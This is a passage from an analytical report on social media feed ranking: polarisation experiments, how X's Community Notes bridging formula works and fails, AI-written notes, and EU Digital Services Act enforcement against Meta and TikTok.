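Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. People dropped out at similar rates from every group, so the comparisons between groups should be fair. Those who stayed may not be typical, though, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X beforehand, the effect on polarisation fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit may have come from changes to X, although the smaller sample also makes an effect harder to detect.

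The extension worked only on desktop computers. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded less than nine minutes a day on the three sites. Their phones still showed the ordinary feeds, so a platform that changed every feed could well have a larger effect.

### Accuracy, deliberation and bridging compared

The experiments used different measures, so the table below allows only a rough comparison.

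| Experiment | Change to the feed | People and length | Feelings about the parties | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Chronological order, no reshares, or fewer like-minded sources | About 23,000 Facebook users for each change, three months | No detectable change | With the chronological feed, time down 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram |
| Jia and colleagues | Anti-democratic posts lower in a mock feed | 558 in the final study, one session | Animosity down 0.25 standard deviations | No measurable loss |
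| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 4,965, seven weeks | No detectable change | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations when on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1,256, seven days of new ranking | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | No significant change in the 2024 version |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 9,386, six-month study | Polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations | Mostly down on Facebook and Reddit, mostly up on X |

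The best evidence is for deliberation, specifically for showing people less hostility. The rankings tested by Jia and colleagues and by Piccardi and colleagues, and the *Downrank Toxic* ranking, all moved hostile posts down and reduced animosity or polarisation. Rewarding constructive traits alone had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. But the two *Uprank* rankings did not differ significantly, so the evidence doesn't establish that only the penalty on hostility works.

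*Add News*, the ranking aimed at accuracy, reduced polarisation more than any other ranking but didn't make people better informed. The researchers tested knowledge with recent political headlines, some of them altered to be false. People with extra news in their feeds did slightly worse than the control group, and the margin of error leaves room for only a tiny improvement. A handful of headlines is a crude test, and people may have learned things it didn't cover. Still, the result gives little support to a law that would require reliable news in feeds to correct false beliefs.

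People may also scroll past the news a feed gives them. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, simulated this with 13,835 artificial users, each run by a language model. At each step, a user saw 40 posts and could like, repost or comment on them, or follow their authors. Two news posts received 7.6% of all these actions when they appeared at random places in the feed, and 40.8% when they were first and third. Doubling the number of news posts to four raised the share from 7.6% to only 12%.

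The simulation suggests that a rule about the amount of reliable news could achieve little if the company put that news far down the feed. But the artificial users seem to react far too strongly to position. They engaged with news about seven times as often when it was at the top. In the Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues, the odds that a person would pick a post were less than twice as high at the top as in sixth to tenth place. The designs differ, but probably not enough to explain such a gap. Li and colleagues checked the effect of adding news against an experiment with people, but not the effect of moving it up.

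The evidence for bridging in the strict sense is the weakest. *Diverse Approval* had the smallest effect on polarisation of the five rankings and cut time on X by about a sixth. The test isn't decisive because the researchers did not systematically check the language model's predictions against real people. Community Notes has an advantage here because it uses ratings from its own users. *Challenging Stereotypes* had a related aim, and its effect on polarisation wasn't significant either.

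### Does ranking matter much?

A sceptic could accept all these results and conclude that ranking hardly matters. The ranking changes that Stray and colleagues tested closed less than 4% of the gap between how people felt about the two parties. They found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They also cite a review of other ways to reduce polarisation, mostly brief one-off exercises, whose average effect was 5.4 degrees. On this view, a law about ranking would pose serious risks to free speech for a benefit that few people would notice.

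Nobody has shown that the effect of a new ranking grows over time. Stray and colleagues think users adapt to a new ranking within about three months, so they had probably measured most of the direct effect by the end of their study. The usual argument for taking a small effect seriously is that it adds up when it reaches everyone and continues for years. A platform can change every feed at once and leave the change in place, whereas one-off exercises, according to the review, are unlikely to last or reach many people.

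If a whole platform adopted a different ranking, people's friends might share different things and creators might write differently. Trials on a few scattered people miss any such changes.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate one such wider effect with a model of Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. The model divides accounts into "leaders", meaning politicians and news outlets, and the users who retweet them. It works in two steps:

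1. It estimates which leaders' posts each user sees, from what similar users retweeted and how often each leader posts.
2. It estimates whether the user retweets those posts, from how often they retweeted the same leader in the previous month.

The researchers fitted the model to each month's real retweets. They could then change the first step to imitate a chronological feed, or the second to imitate campaigns that teach people to spot manipulation or remind them to think about accuracy.

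In the simulation, when everyone had a chronological feed, people spread their attention over more leaders, and the audiences of different leaders overlapped more. Both effects appeared in every month, with a modest drop in retweets. The campaigns aimed at users' behaviour left this overlap almost unchanged. Pisani and colleagues argue that the Meta experiment could not have detected such a change, because it measured individuals and not how audiences overlapped.

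They also looked for a ranking that would increase retweets and improve the other two measures, but the one they found had only about a tenth of the chronological feed's benefits. This is less encouraging than the result from X, where some of the new rankings reduced polarisation and increased time spent.

The model is seriously limited as evidence for the argument about wider effects. It takes the leaders' posts as given, so politicians and news outlets never change what they write. It also assumes that people retweet only leaders they retweeted the month before, so nobody can discover a new account. Gauthier and colleagues think such discovery matters most. Finally, people whose audiences overlap don't necessarily like each other more.

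How creators would respond is therefore still mostly a guess. Facebook's 2018 change showed that they do adapt to a new formula, but adaptation could strengthen or weaken the effect, so the small effects in these experiments could underestimate or overestimate what would happen on a real platform. Nobody in a trial writes posts to fool the classifier, but if everyone knew that a platform rewarded compassion and reasoning, political campaigns would learn to attack their opponents in a compassionate and well-reasoned tone.

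None of these trials tests a legal mandate. In the experiments with new objectives, researchers who wanted the ranking to work chose the measure, dropped classifiers that failed and applied the ranking to volunteers. A company under a legal duty might want the ranking to fail, especially if it reduced the time users spent on the platform. A 7% cut in time spent on Facebook would give Meta a good reason to look for a way around the rule. X might gain from several of these rankings and could adopt them without any law.

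## Community Notes: what a working bridging system shows

Bridging in the strict sense had the weakest results in the feed trials, but since 2022 X has used it for the narrower job of choosing which corrections to show under posts. The system, Community Notes, began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes, with a link to a source, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

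X publishes the code for Community Notes and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders know far more about it than about any large feed. Published notes are mostly accurate and reduce the spread of misleading posts. But about nine in ten proposed notes are never published, and notes on political subjects are among the most likely to disappear after publication.

### The formula

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula while working at Twitter. It predicts the rating that each person would give each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

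predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how readily people call notes helpful, and the rater intercept is higher for raters who are more generous than average. The two factors place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and it is used as the note's score.

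The system infers which side each rater is on using only a huge, mostly empty table of who rated which note and how. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce those ratings. Suppose Ann and Ben nearly always agree about notes, and Carla nearly always disagrees with both. The predictions will fit better if Ann and Ben have factors with the same sign and Carla has one with the opposite sign. Across many thousands of raters, this produces a scale. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team, reports that the scale typically corresponds to political orientation, because that is the main thing raters disagree about.

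The search also penalises large numbers, five times as heavily for intercepts (0.15) as for factors (0.03). The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can, and only the remaining approval counts towards the note's intercept. Wojcik and colleagues chose this weighting because they cared more about keeping bad notes off Twitter than about showing every good one.

In the 2022 version, a note appeared if its intercept was at least 0.40. The system labelled it "not helpful" if the intercept was −0.08 or below, and anything in between needed more ratings. According to Selvam and colleagues, 0.40 was still the typical threshold in 2026. X has added other conditions over the years. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a note's factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5, so a note that leans heavily to one side fails even with a high intercept.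 A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale, and sometimes more.

### An example with 80 raters against 20

Suppose 80 raters are on one side of the scale and 20 on the other. The larger side likes note A and the smaller side hates it, while both sides approve of note B equally. For simplicity, the larger side is at +1 and the smaller at −1, the overall mean and rater intercept add up to 0.2, and the penalties apply once per rating.

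| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 80 | 95% | 70% |
| Approval among the 20 | 10% | 70% |
| Approval among all 100 | 78% | 70% |
| Average of the two sides | 0.525 | 0.70 |
| Note intercept if the model ignored viewpoints | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Note intercept with viewpoints | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Note factor | 0.44 | 0.05 |

A majority vote would favour note A over note B. Without its viewpoint term, the model would also favour A, and both notes would pass the threshold of 0.40. With the term, only B passes.

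The model calculates these scores by fitting a straight line through the approval at each end of the scale and using the line's height in the middle. Without penalties, that height would be the average of the two sides' approval, even though one side had four times as many raters. Subtracting the 0.2 would then give A and B intercepts of 0.325 and 0.50. The penalties lower both scores, so B passes only narrowly and would fail at 69% approval from each side.

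The penalties matter most when only one side rates a note. If none of the 20 had rated note A, its approval would be 95%, but its intercept would fall to 0.12. The ratings could be explained almost equally well by the note being good or by it suiting the only people who rated it, and the second explanation incurs a smaller penalty.

Real raters are spread along the whole scale, so the system only approximates an average of two sides. It uses a single scale. Selvam and colleagues explain that with more dimensions it might bridge differences in writing style, tone or humour, which don't need bridging. But a mostly political scale misses other divides.

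### Whether the notes work

Before the public launch, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading posts with or without a note, then asked whether they agreed with the post's main claim. In a December 2021 test with 7,387 people, notes chosen by the bridging formula made users 41% less likely to agree. The pilot's earlier rule, which required 84% of raters to call a note helpful, chose notes that reduced agreement by 22%. Users in both parties also found the bridging formula's notes more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

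The 41% is probably too high, because the team used this survey to choose among eight formulas, and the formula that scores best in such a comparison has usually benefited from some luck. A second survey in April 2022, with 15,935 people, tested only the chosen formula and found a 26% reduction. It also included some notes that scored too low to appear on Twitter, which may have weakened the effect. The notes worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans.

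In these surveys, people who saw a note were less likely to agree with the post's claim, but their ratings of the post's accuracy hardly changed. This should interest anyone who wants to measure accuracy by asking users. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that people can accept that a specific fact is wrong and still feel that the post captures some larger truth.

The formula measures agreement rather than truth, so the accuracy of the notes needs a separate check. In a 2024 paper in the journal *JAMA*, medical researchers judged 97.5% of 205 published notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate. That is impressive for volunteers writing on a divisive subject. It helps that notes must cite a source and that few false claims appeal to both sides. However, vaccines are only one topic, and there is plenty of published research on them to cite.

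Notes also change what people share. In Twitter's own live test, people who saw a note were significantly less likely to reshare the post. Researchers later tracked posts on X and compared those that received a note with a blend of similar posts that had none. Reposts fell by almost half after the note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts came before the note.

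Researchers at the University of Rochester and elsewhere estimated that a public note also makes a post's author about a third more likely to delete the post. They compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the threshold of 0.40, where a few ratings either way decide whether a note appears.

Selvam and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which Americans across the political spectrum trusted Community Notes more than simple "misleading" labels. The main reason seems to have been that notes explain what is wrong, which a professional fact-checker could also do. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people trust a note because a mixed crowd approved it.

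### Most notes never appear

By January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million notes and given them 126.9 million ratings. X was showing 7.9% of the notes, 4% had failed, and 88.1% were still waiting for enough ratings or agreement. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, puts the share still waiting at 88% in October 2026 and describes it as fairly stable over three years. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* gives the share of visible notes as 10.9%.

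Many of the notes that aren't shown are rightly left out, because some are wrong or argumentative, and several people may write notes on a post that needs only one. The low percentage of notes shown therefore indicates how many the system leaves undecided, but it is not a failure rate.

Notes can also disappear after the public has seen them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 10% of them, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later lost their status, so only about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed up. The study also examined 35 million ratings and found that the number of ratings jumped after a note went public. People who usually agreed with the note's author added more support, and people who usually disagreed added more opposition. The added opposition caused much of the later loss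 of status.

The first raters had agreed across the political divide, but the much larger group that arrived after publication was more partisan. A system that relies on ratings from only a few hundred interested people may therefore overestimate agreement among everyone who sees the post.

The other long-standing complaint is that notes appear too slowly. A comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, also found this. It links such criticism to a new way of combining ratings that X began to pilot in November 2025.

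### Divisive subjects

Chuai and colleagues found that notes were more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health, and from posts by influential authors. Notes also disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning authors. The study can't show whether this was because the notes were worse or the raters were more hostile.

NewsGuard examined false claims on X about last autumn's American midterm elections and found that 93.1% had no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had been corrected. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, decided which claims were false. People who distrust fact-checkers might dispute some of its choices, but disagreement over a few would hardly change the result.

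*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example of a well-supported correction failing. DiResta, who studies election rumours, looked at claims that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. A right-wing influencer had posted screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated the count, and Elon Musk helped spread the allegation. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it. People and AI programs wrote notes, but none passed.

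The formula worked as its designers intended here. A note that one side rejects gets a low intercept, however good its evidence is. Requiring agreement makes notes credible to people who distrust experts, but it also gives each side a near-veto over corrections of falsehoods it favours. Wojcik and colleagues accepted this drawback when they put more weight on avoiding bad notes than on showing good ones, but a regulator who wanted accurate information on contested subjects might not.

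### Coordinated raters

Anyone with a large following can also urge supporters to rate a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note became public about three hours after the claim was posted. The account that posted it then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its public status after about a day. The journalists found at least twenty other cases of this channel or another urging subscribers to rate notes.

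The timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't prove it, because Chuai and colleagues showed that notes often attract opposition after publication without any organised effort.

Researchers have also tested the formula in simulations. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* added a minority of raters who deliberately mark helpful notes down, and found that they could distort which notes appear. Selvam and colleagues tested the core formula without X's other safeguards, and estimated that coordinated raters could push up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings each. The real system is harder to manipulate, but people outside X can't easily tell how much harder.

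X's defences mostly test whether a note would still pass without certain ratings. The system looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and can drop their ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. The newest safeguard, which X introduced because of the work with Stanford, recalculates each score using only ratings from people X asked to rate the note. If the score changes too much, the note doesn't appear.

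All of these defences have drawbacks. Stricter identity checks would keep out some honest volunteers, and a higher threshold would make notes even slower and rarer. The published data that let researchers find the weakness would also help someone exploit it. Selvam and colleagues still favour publishing the data, and their own paper is a good argument for it because it led to a repair.

### AI programs as authors

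Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI programs that write notes. In the first seven months, 24 active AI accounts produced 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. A year after the launch, AI programs were writing most of the notes that the public saw.

X itself runs the largest AI writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, reports that their open-source "Community Writer" produces 52% of the notes that pass. DiResta counted 55% for September, from six accounts, and noted that few people had known X ran them. The share is so high mainly because the accounts write so many notes. In June, they drafted about 240,000, of which about 3,600 passed. Counting notes that they later delete, about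 9% of their notes are rated helpful, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific human writers.

X's own AI note writers also have advantages over outside ones. They can search posts on X for free, while outsiders have to pay, and they are the first to propose a note on 90% of the posts that another AI program also covers. New AI writers may submit only ten notes a day until they build a good record.

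Twitter created the system partly so that the company would no longer decide what counts as misinformation. DiResta thinks X has now taken back much of that power. Miller and colleagues reply that users still control which notes appear, because only human ratings count. They add that users' requests and posts determine which posts the AI programs see.

Both are right about different steps. X can't publish a note that raters reject, and there is no sign that it uses its programs to favour a political side. But raters can choose only among the notes they are shown, just as a feed's ranking formula can rank only the posts that an earlier search retrieved. A company that writes most of the successful notes influences which errors are corrected and how the corrections are worded, even though the bridging formula stays the same.

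### Meta, TikTok and Google

Meta adopted the idea in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Its public guide, *Community Notes*, describes rules much like X's. A note needs agreement between people who have disagreed in the past, contributors must rate ten notes before their ratings count, and a published note can disappear during its first two weeks. X and Meta use the same type of formula, according to Selvam and colleagues.

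Under Meta's old programme, Facebook showed a post to fewer people once fact-checkers had rated it false. A community note does not affect how far a post can spread, although Meta does keep ads away from posts with notes for now. The switch to bridging therefore removed an accuracy signal from the ranking of American feeds without replacing it.

Meta's results so far look thin. In September 2026 Meta announced that more than 1.4 million contributors had produced over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is about one note for every 28 contributors. Contributors may lose interest if their notes never appear. Many may also have signed up without intending to write, as happens in most volunteer projects, so the ratio is a poor measure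 of success or failure.

In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found Meta's notes on only 3% of false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. After the midterms, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that the system had put notes on politicians' posts, though some of the notes weren't fact checks.

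Outsiders can't study Meta's notes the way they can study X's. According to its guide, Meta is still working out how best to share information about the system. It has begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it will keep its professional fact-checkers until it is confident that notes work well.

TikTok opened its version, Footnotes, to American users in July 2025 with nearly 80,000 approved contributors. It kept its professional fact-checking and added the notes to it, which seems more sensible than replacing it, given how few proposed notes are shown on X. Google has tried notes on YouTube. Selvam and colleagues know of no published formula for either company's system, so outsiders largely have to trust the claim that these systems use bridging.

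### From labelling posts to ranking them

Community Notes shows that a company can calculate agreement across a political divide for millions of people without asking how anyone votes, and can publish the method. A legislator who wanted bridging in feeds could cite it as a working example, but would have to solve several problems that mostly don't arise with notes.

The biggest difference between Community Notes and a feed that rewards bridging is what happens when people don't agree. If a note fails to win support from both sides, the post underneath stays as it was, whereas a post that fails the same test in the feed moves down and fewer people see it. Most notes fail, and the same standard applied to posts would push down a great deal of ordinary political argument. Notes can use a strict formula because doing nothing is a fairly harmless default, which a feed lacks.

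A feed would also need far more ratings than posts receive. X's volunteers have failed to settle 88% of notes, and a feed has to rank thousands of new posts within moments. Even a three-hour wait, which would be quick for a note, would be too long for breaking news. A platform would therefore have to predict how each side would respond, as the *Diverse Approval* ranking did with a language model, and Community Notes provides little evidence about how well that works.

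A platform could instead use likes, which arrive quickly and in huge numbers, but likes measure something different from note ratings. Raters of notes volunteer to judge whether a short text helps people understand a post, while someone scrolling through a feed may like a photo because a friend took it. Using everyone's likes would also remove some protection against manipulation, because contributors to Community Notes need a verified phone number and a feed's users may not.

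X and Meta also chose this system themselves. X built and repaired it because it wanted notes to work, or at least wanted people to trust them. Notes affect a small share of posts, so they reduce engagement only slightly, unlike the *Diverse Approval* ranking on X. A company that had to apply bridging to its whole feed against its own interests could use the same freedom over details to weaken the rule. In the example above, X could block note B by raising the threshold, which it sets itself, from 0.40 to 0.41.

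Related methods have been used to rank content in other settings. On Polis, an online tool for public consultations, people vote on short statements. The tool groups participants by how they vote and moves up the statements that win support in every group. Wojcik and colleagues list it as a forerunner of their work. However, Polis participants come to discuss a particular question and have no reason to expect entertainment.

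In June 2025, X began extending bridging from notes to ordinary posts. It asked some Community Notes contributors to rate posts whose early likes came from people who usually disagree, and planned to label the posts that won enough agreement. Such a label would show readers that a post has broad appeal without moving other posts down. This is a milder change than a bridging feed, and critics of state control would probably accept it more readily, but it would not change what the feed optimises for.

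## What the Digital Services Act requires and what has changed

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the first of which had to comply from August 2023. Several of its articles cover recommender systems, but none specifies what a feed must optimise for. Companies have responded by writing many documents and adding some settings. There is much less evidence that any large social network has changed how its main feed ranks posts.

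### Article 27: explaining the ranking

Article 27 covers all but the smallest platforms. A platform must set out the "main parameters" of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, name the criteria that matter most, and explain why some count for more than others. If it offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them at any time through a control that is easy to reach from the feed.

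Article 27 requires a platform to describe its recommender system but does not restrict which system it chooses. A platform could rank posts purely by how angry they make people and still comply with the article, provided it explained this clearly.

The explanation can also be vague. Article 27 doesn't require platforms to publish weights, as X does, so a platform could probably comply by listing "how likely you are to like or share a post" among its main criteria. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) points out that terms such as "most significant" and "plain and intelligible language" are undefined, which leaves companies and their auditors to interpret them.

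Explanations can also be wrong. TikTok tells users why it recommended a particular video. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, some test accounts had never commented on anything, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed them.

### Article 38: a feed without profiling

Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things like someone's interests. This restricts the data that version may use, but the platform still chooses what it optimises for. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so other people's engagement determines what each user sees.

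Some of these feeds are easier to find than others. Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from a Finnish public fund, gives LinkedIn five out of five for usability because people can switch either temporarily or permanently. On TikTok, users have to open the settings, go to "Content preferences" and turn off "Personalised feeds". EDRi (2026), an association of digital-rights groups, has filed a complaint alleging that YouTube's option isn't directly and easily accessible.

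There seems to be no public figure for how many people use non-profiled feeds. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, may not know the number. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into how often users switch to these feeds.

Figures for other controls suggest the number is low. By March 2025, 2.6 million people in the EU had used TikTok's keyword and hashtag filters, according to company figures quoted in *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026). That is just under 2% of the monthly users listed for TikTok in the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*. In Britain, where the DSA doesn't apply, the regulator Ofcom found that 26% of users had ever tried some kind of content control. Only 38% of them said it improved their experience, and 44% noticed no change.

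People may avoid these feeds because they prefer the personalised one, or because the platform makes them hard to find and keep. A Dutch court case dealt with the second possibility.

### *Bits of Freedom v. Meta*

Facebook and Instagram already had a chronological feed in 2025, but it wasn't prominent, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever the user closed them. In April, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained about this to Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator in Ireland, where Meta's EU business is based. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam, hoping to change the design before the Dutch election on 29 October.

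The district court ruled against Meta on 2 October. It held that someone who picks a non-profiled feed and then opens another part of the app has not chosen to go back to profiling. Asking people to choose again in every session causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy, the court said. It ordered Meta to do two things for Dutch users within two weeks:

- keep a user's choice of feed when they move around the app or close and reopen it;
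- make the non-profiled option directly accessible on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's Android home page, and in the Reels (short video) sections of both services.

Each day of delay would cost Meta €100,000, up to a maximum of €5 million. Meta said it "fundamentally" disagreed and would appeal, SpaceDaily reported. Meta had argued in court that any order should end with the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. As Fabbri notes, an order on those terms would have expired before Meta had to change anything.

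The appeal court suspended the order until 31 December, so the election took place without the changes. Meta made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. It had said it would need at least twice that long. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), about 4% of users had to wait until mid-March because Meta was still fixing bugs.

By then Meta no longer disputed in this appeal that it had broken the DSA, although it said it would dispute this later in full proceedings. The appeal court upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, finding €5 million too weak an incentive. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) puts Meta's revenue at about $650 million a day, which makes the new maximum less than half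 an hour's revenue.

Bits of Freedom lost on some points. It argued that Instagram users wouldn't realise that a small arrow beside "For You" led to another feed, but the court thought most people would recognise a drop-down menu. The court didn't examine the group's complaint that the non-profiled version lacked essential functions, because the group had not attached a claim to it. A company could therefore obey both orders and still make the alternative feed unpleasant to use.

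In May 2026 Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, it may be able to bring back the old design in the Netherlands. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is now considering the wider European question, and opened formal inquiries into Facebook and Instagram that same month. Its *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) says the inquiries will examine whether users can easily choose a non-profiled feed and whether the design manipulates them out of choosing one.

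The Dutch case is probably the clearest example of the DSA changing how a social media feed works. Meta had a commercial reason to resist, since chronological feeds cut the time people spent on its apps in the 2020 tests. But the court changed only a setting, and anyone who doesn't use it still gets the feed Meta designed. Meta could easily measure the setting's effect by comparing the Netherlands with Belgium before and after January 2026.

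### Articles 34 and 35: assessing and reducing risks

Articles 34 and 35 go further than the duties on disclosure and choice, because they concern the effects of the whole service. Every year, very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design and use. The law lists four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
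- harm to public health, minors and people's physical or mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. Adapting the recommender system is one of the measures it lists, but the company initially decides which to use. If a platform found that teenagers were staying up late to watch videos, it could change the ranking, silence notifications at night, or show a message suggesting a break.

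The most visible result is the risk reports. Chapman and Steinberg, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compared the reports that Meta and TikTok published in November 2025. Meta sorts its risks into 22 "problem areas" that match its internal teams, which makes it hard to see how a particular design might cause a particular harm. TikTok treats its "For You" feed as a risk across all its categories. Both reports describe many safety measures but give little evidence that they work.

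Many of the measures are settings. TikTok's report lists topic controls, keyword filters, a screen-time dashboard, and "Time Away", which lets parents block the app at certain hours.

TikTok also describes some real limits on ranking. It spreads out videos about subjects such as extreme dieting and mental health so that they don't fill a person's feed, and it doesn't recommend videos made by anyone under 16. However, TikTok announced the first of these policies in December 2021, ten months before the EU adopted the DSA, so its inclusion in a risk report doesn't show that the law caused it.

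The risk duties led to one clear product change, in TikTok Lite. This version of the app let users earn points for tasks such as watching videos and exchange the points for rewards. The Commission opened a case on 22 April 2024, and TikTok suspended the scheme two days later. By 5 August it had made a binding promise to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently (EU Reporter, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). The withdrawal was quick, but it left TikTok's ranking unchanged, and TikTok lost little because the scheme was new and had launched only in France and Spain.

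### The disinformation code

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation is the closest thing to an accuracy objective in the DSA system. It began as a separate voluntary code, and the EU brought it under the DSA in July 2025. Its signatories include Google, Meta and TikTok.

Signatories to the code agree to limit the viral spread of disinformation. One suggested method is a recommender system that uses clear and transparent criteria to make authoritative information more prominent and disinformation less so. Signatories also commit to telling users the main criteria the system uses to move information up or down.

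The code commits companies to giving authoritative sources more weight and showing people less disinformation, but it sets no minimum weight and no target for the reduction, so a quality term with very little weight might be enough to comply. The company also chooses the criteria for "authoritative". This largely avoids the objection that the state would be deciding what is true, but it lets the company decide what its commitment means in practice.

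Joining the code is still voluntary. Companies can choose which commitments to accept, and Twitter left in 2023. Bringing the code under the DSA gives it more force, because independent auditors must now check whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Commission can consider the code when it judges a company's measures under Article 35. It is hard to tell whether this has changed any platform's ranking, because Facebook and YouTube were already using signals of accuracy or authority before 2025.

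### The addictive-design cases

In 2026 the Commission began using the risk duties to challenge how feeds are designed. On 6 February, two years after opening its investigation, it announced a preliminary finding against TikTok. A preliminary finding is a provisional charge that the company can contest before the Commission makes a final decision.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and "highly personalised" recommender system. It said TikTok had failed to properly assess how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. TikTok's screen-time tools seemed to help little because users can easily dismiss them. The Commission said TikTok needs to change the "basic design" of its service,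 for instance by phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommender system.

The announcement didn't explain what "adapting" the system would involve. A month later, the full findings were still unpublished (Verfassungsblog, *Just One More Video…*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

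The Commission made a similar finding about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. It said Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender systems "less engagement-oriented". The law firm Slaughter and May called the last demand a direct challenge to the main purpose of these systems and to what attracts the advertisers who pay for them.

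That demand is the closest the Commission has come to setting a feed's objective. The Commission specified what the feed should optimise for less, but not what it should optimise for instead, so accuracy, bridging and users' stated preferences would all be acceptable. The demand is also hard to apply to a formula, because halving every weight would leave the order of posts unchanged. The Commission would do better to look at results, such as how long teenagers scroll at night.

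Neither company has to change anything yet. The Commission had made no final decision in either case when it last updated its list on 6 November, though it added a further preliminary finding against TikTok that day over harmful "rabbit holes". Meta can inspect the case file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, or about three weeks' revenue.

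In the only comparable case against a social network, the final decision came about seventeen months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, the Commission would decide on TikTok in July 2027 and on Meta in December 2027, and appeals could then take years. Julian Morgan makes a similar estimate in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) and suspects that the Commission's real aim is to negotiate. A company can offer binding commitments to settle a case, as TikTok did over TikTok Lite.

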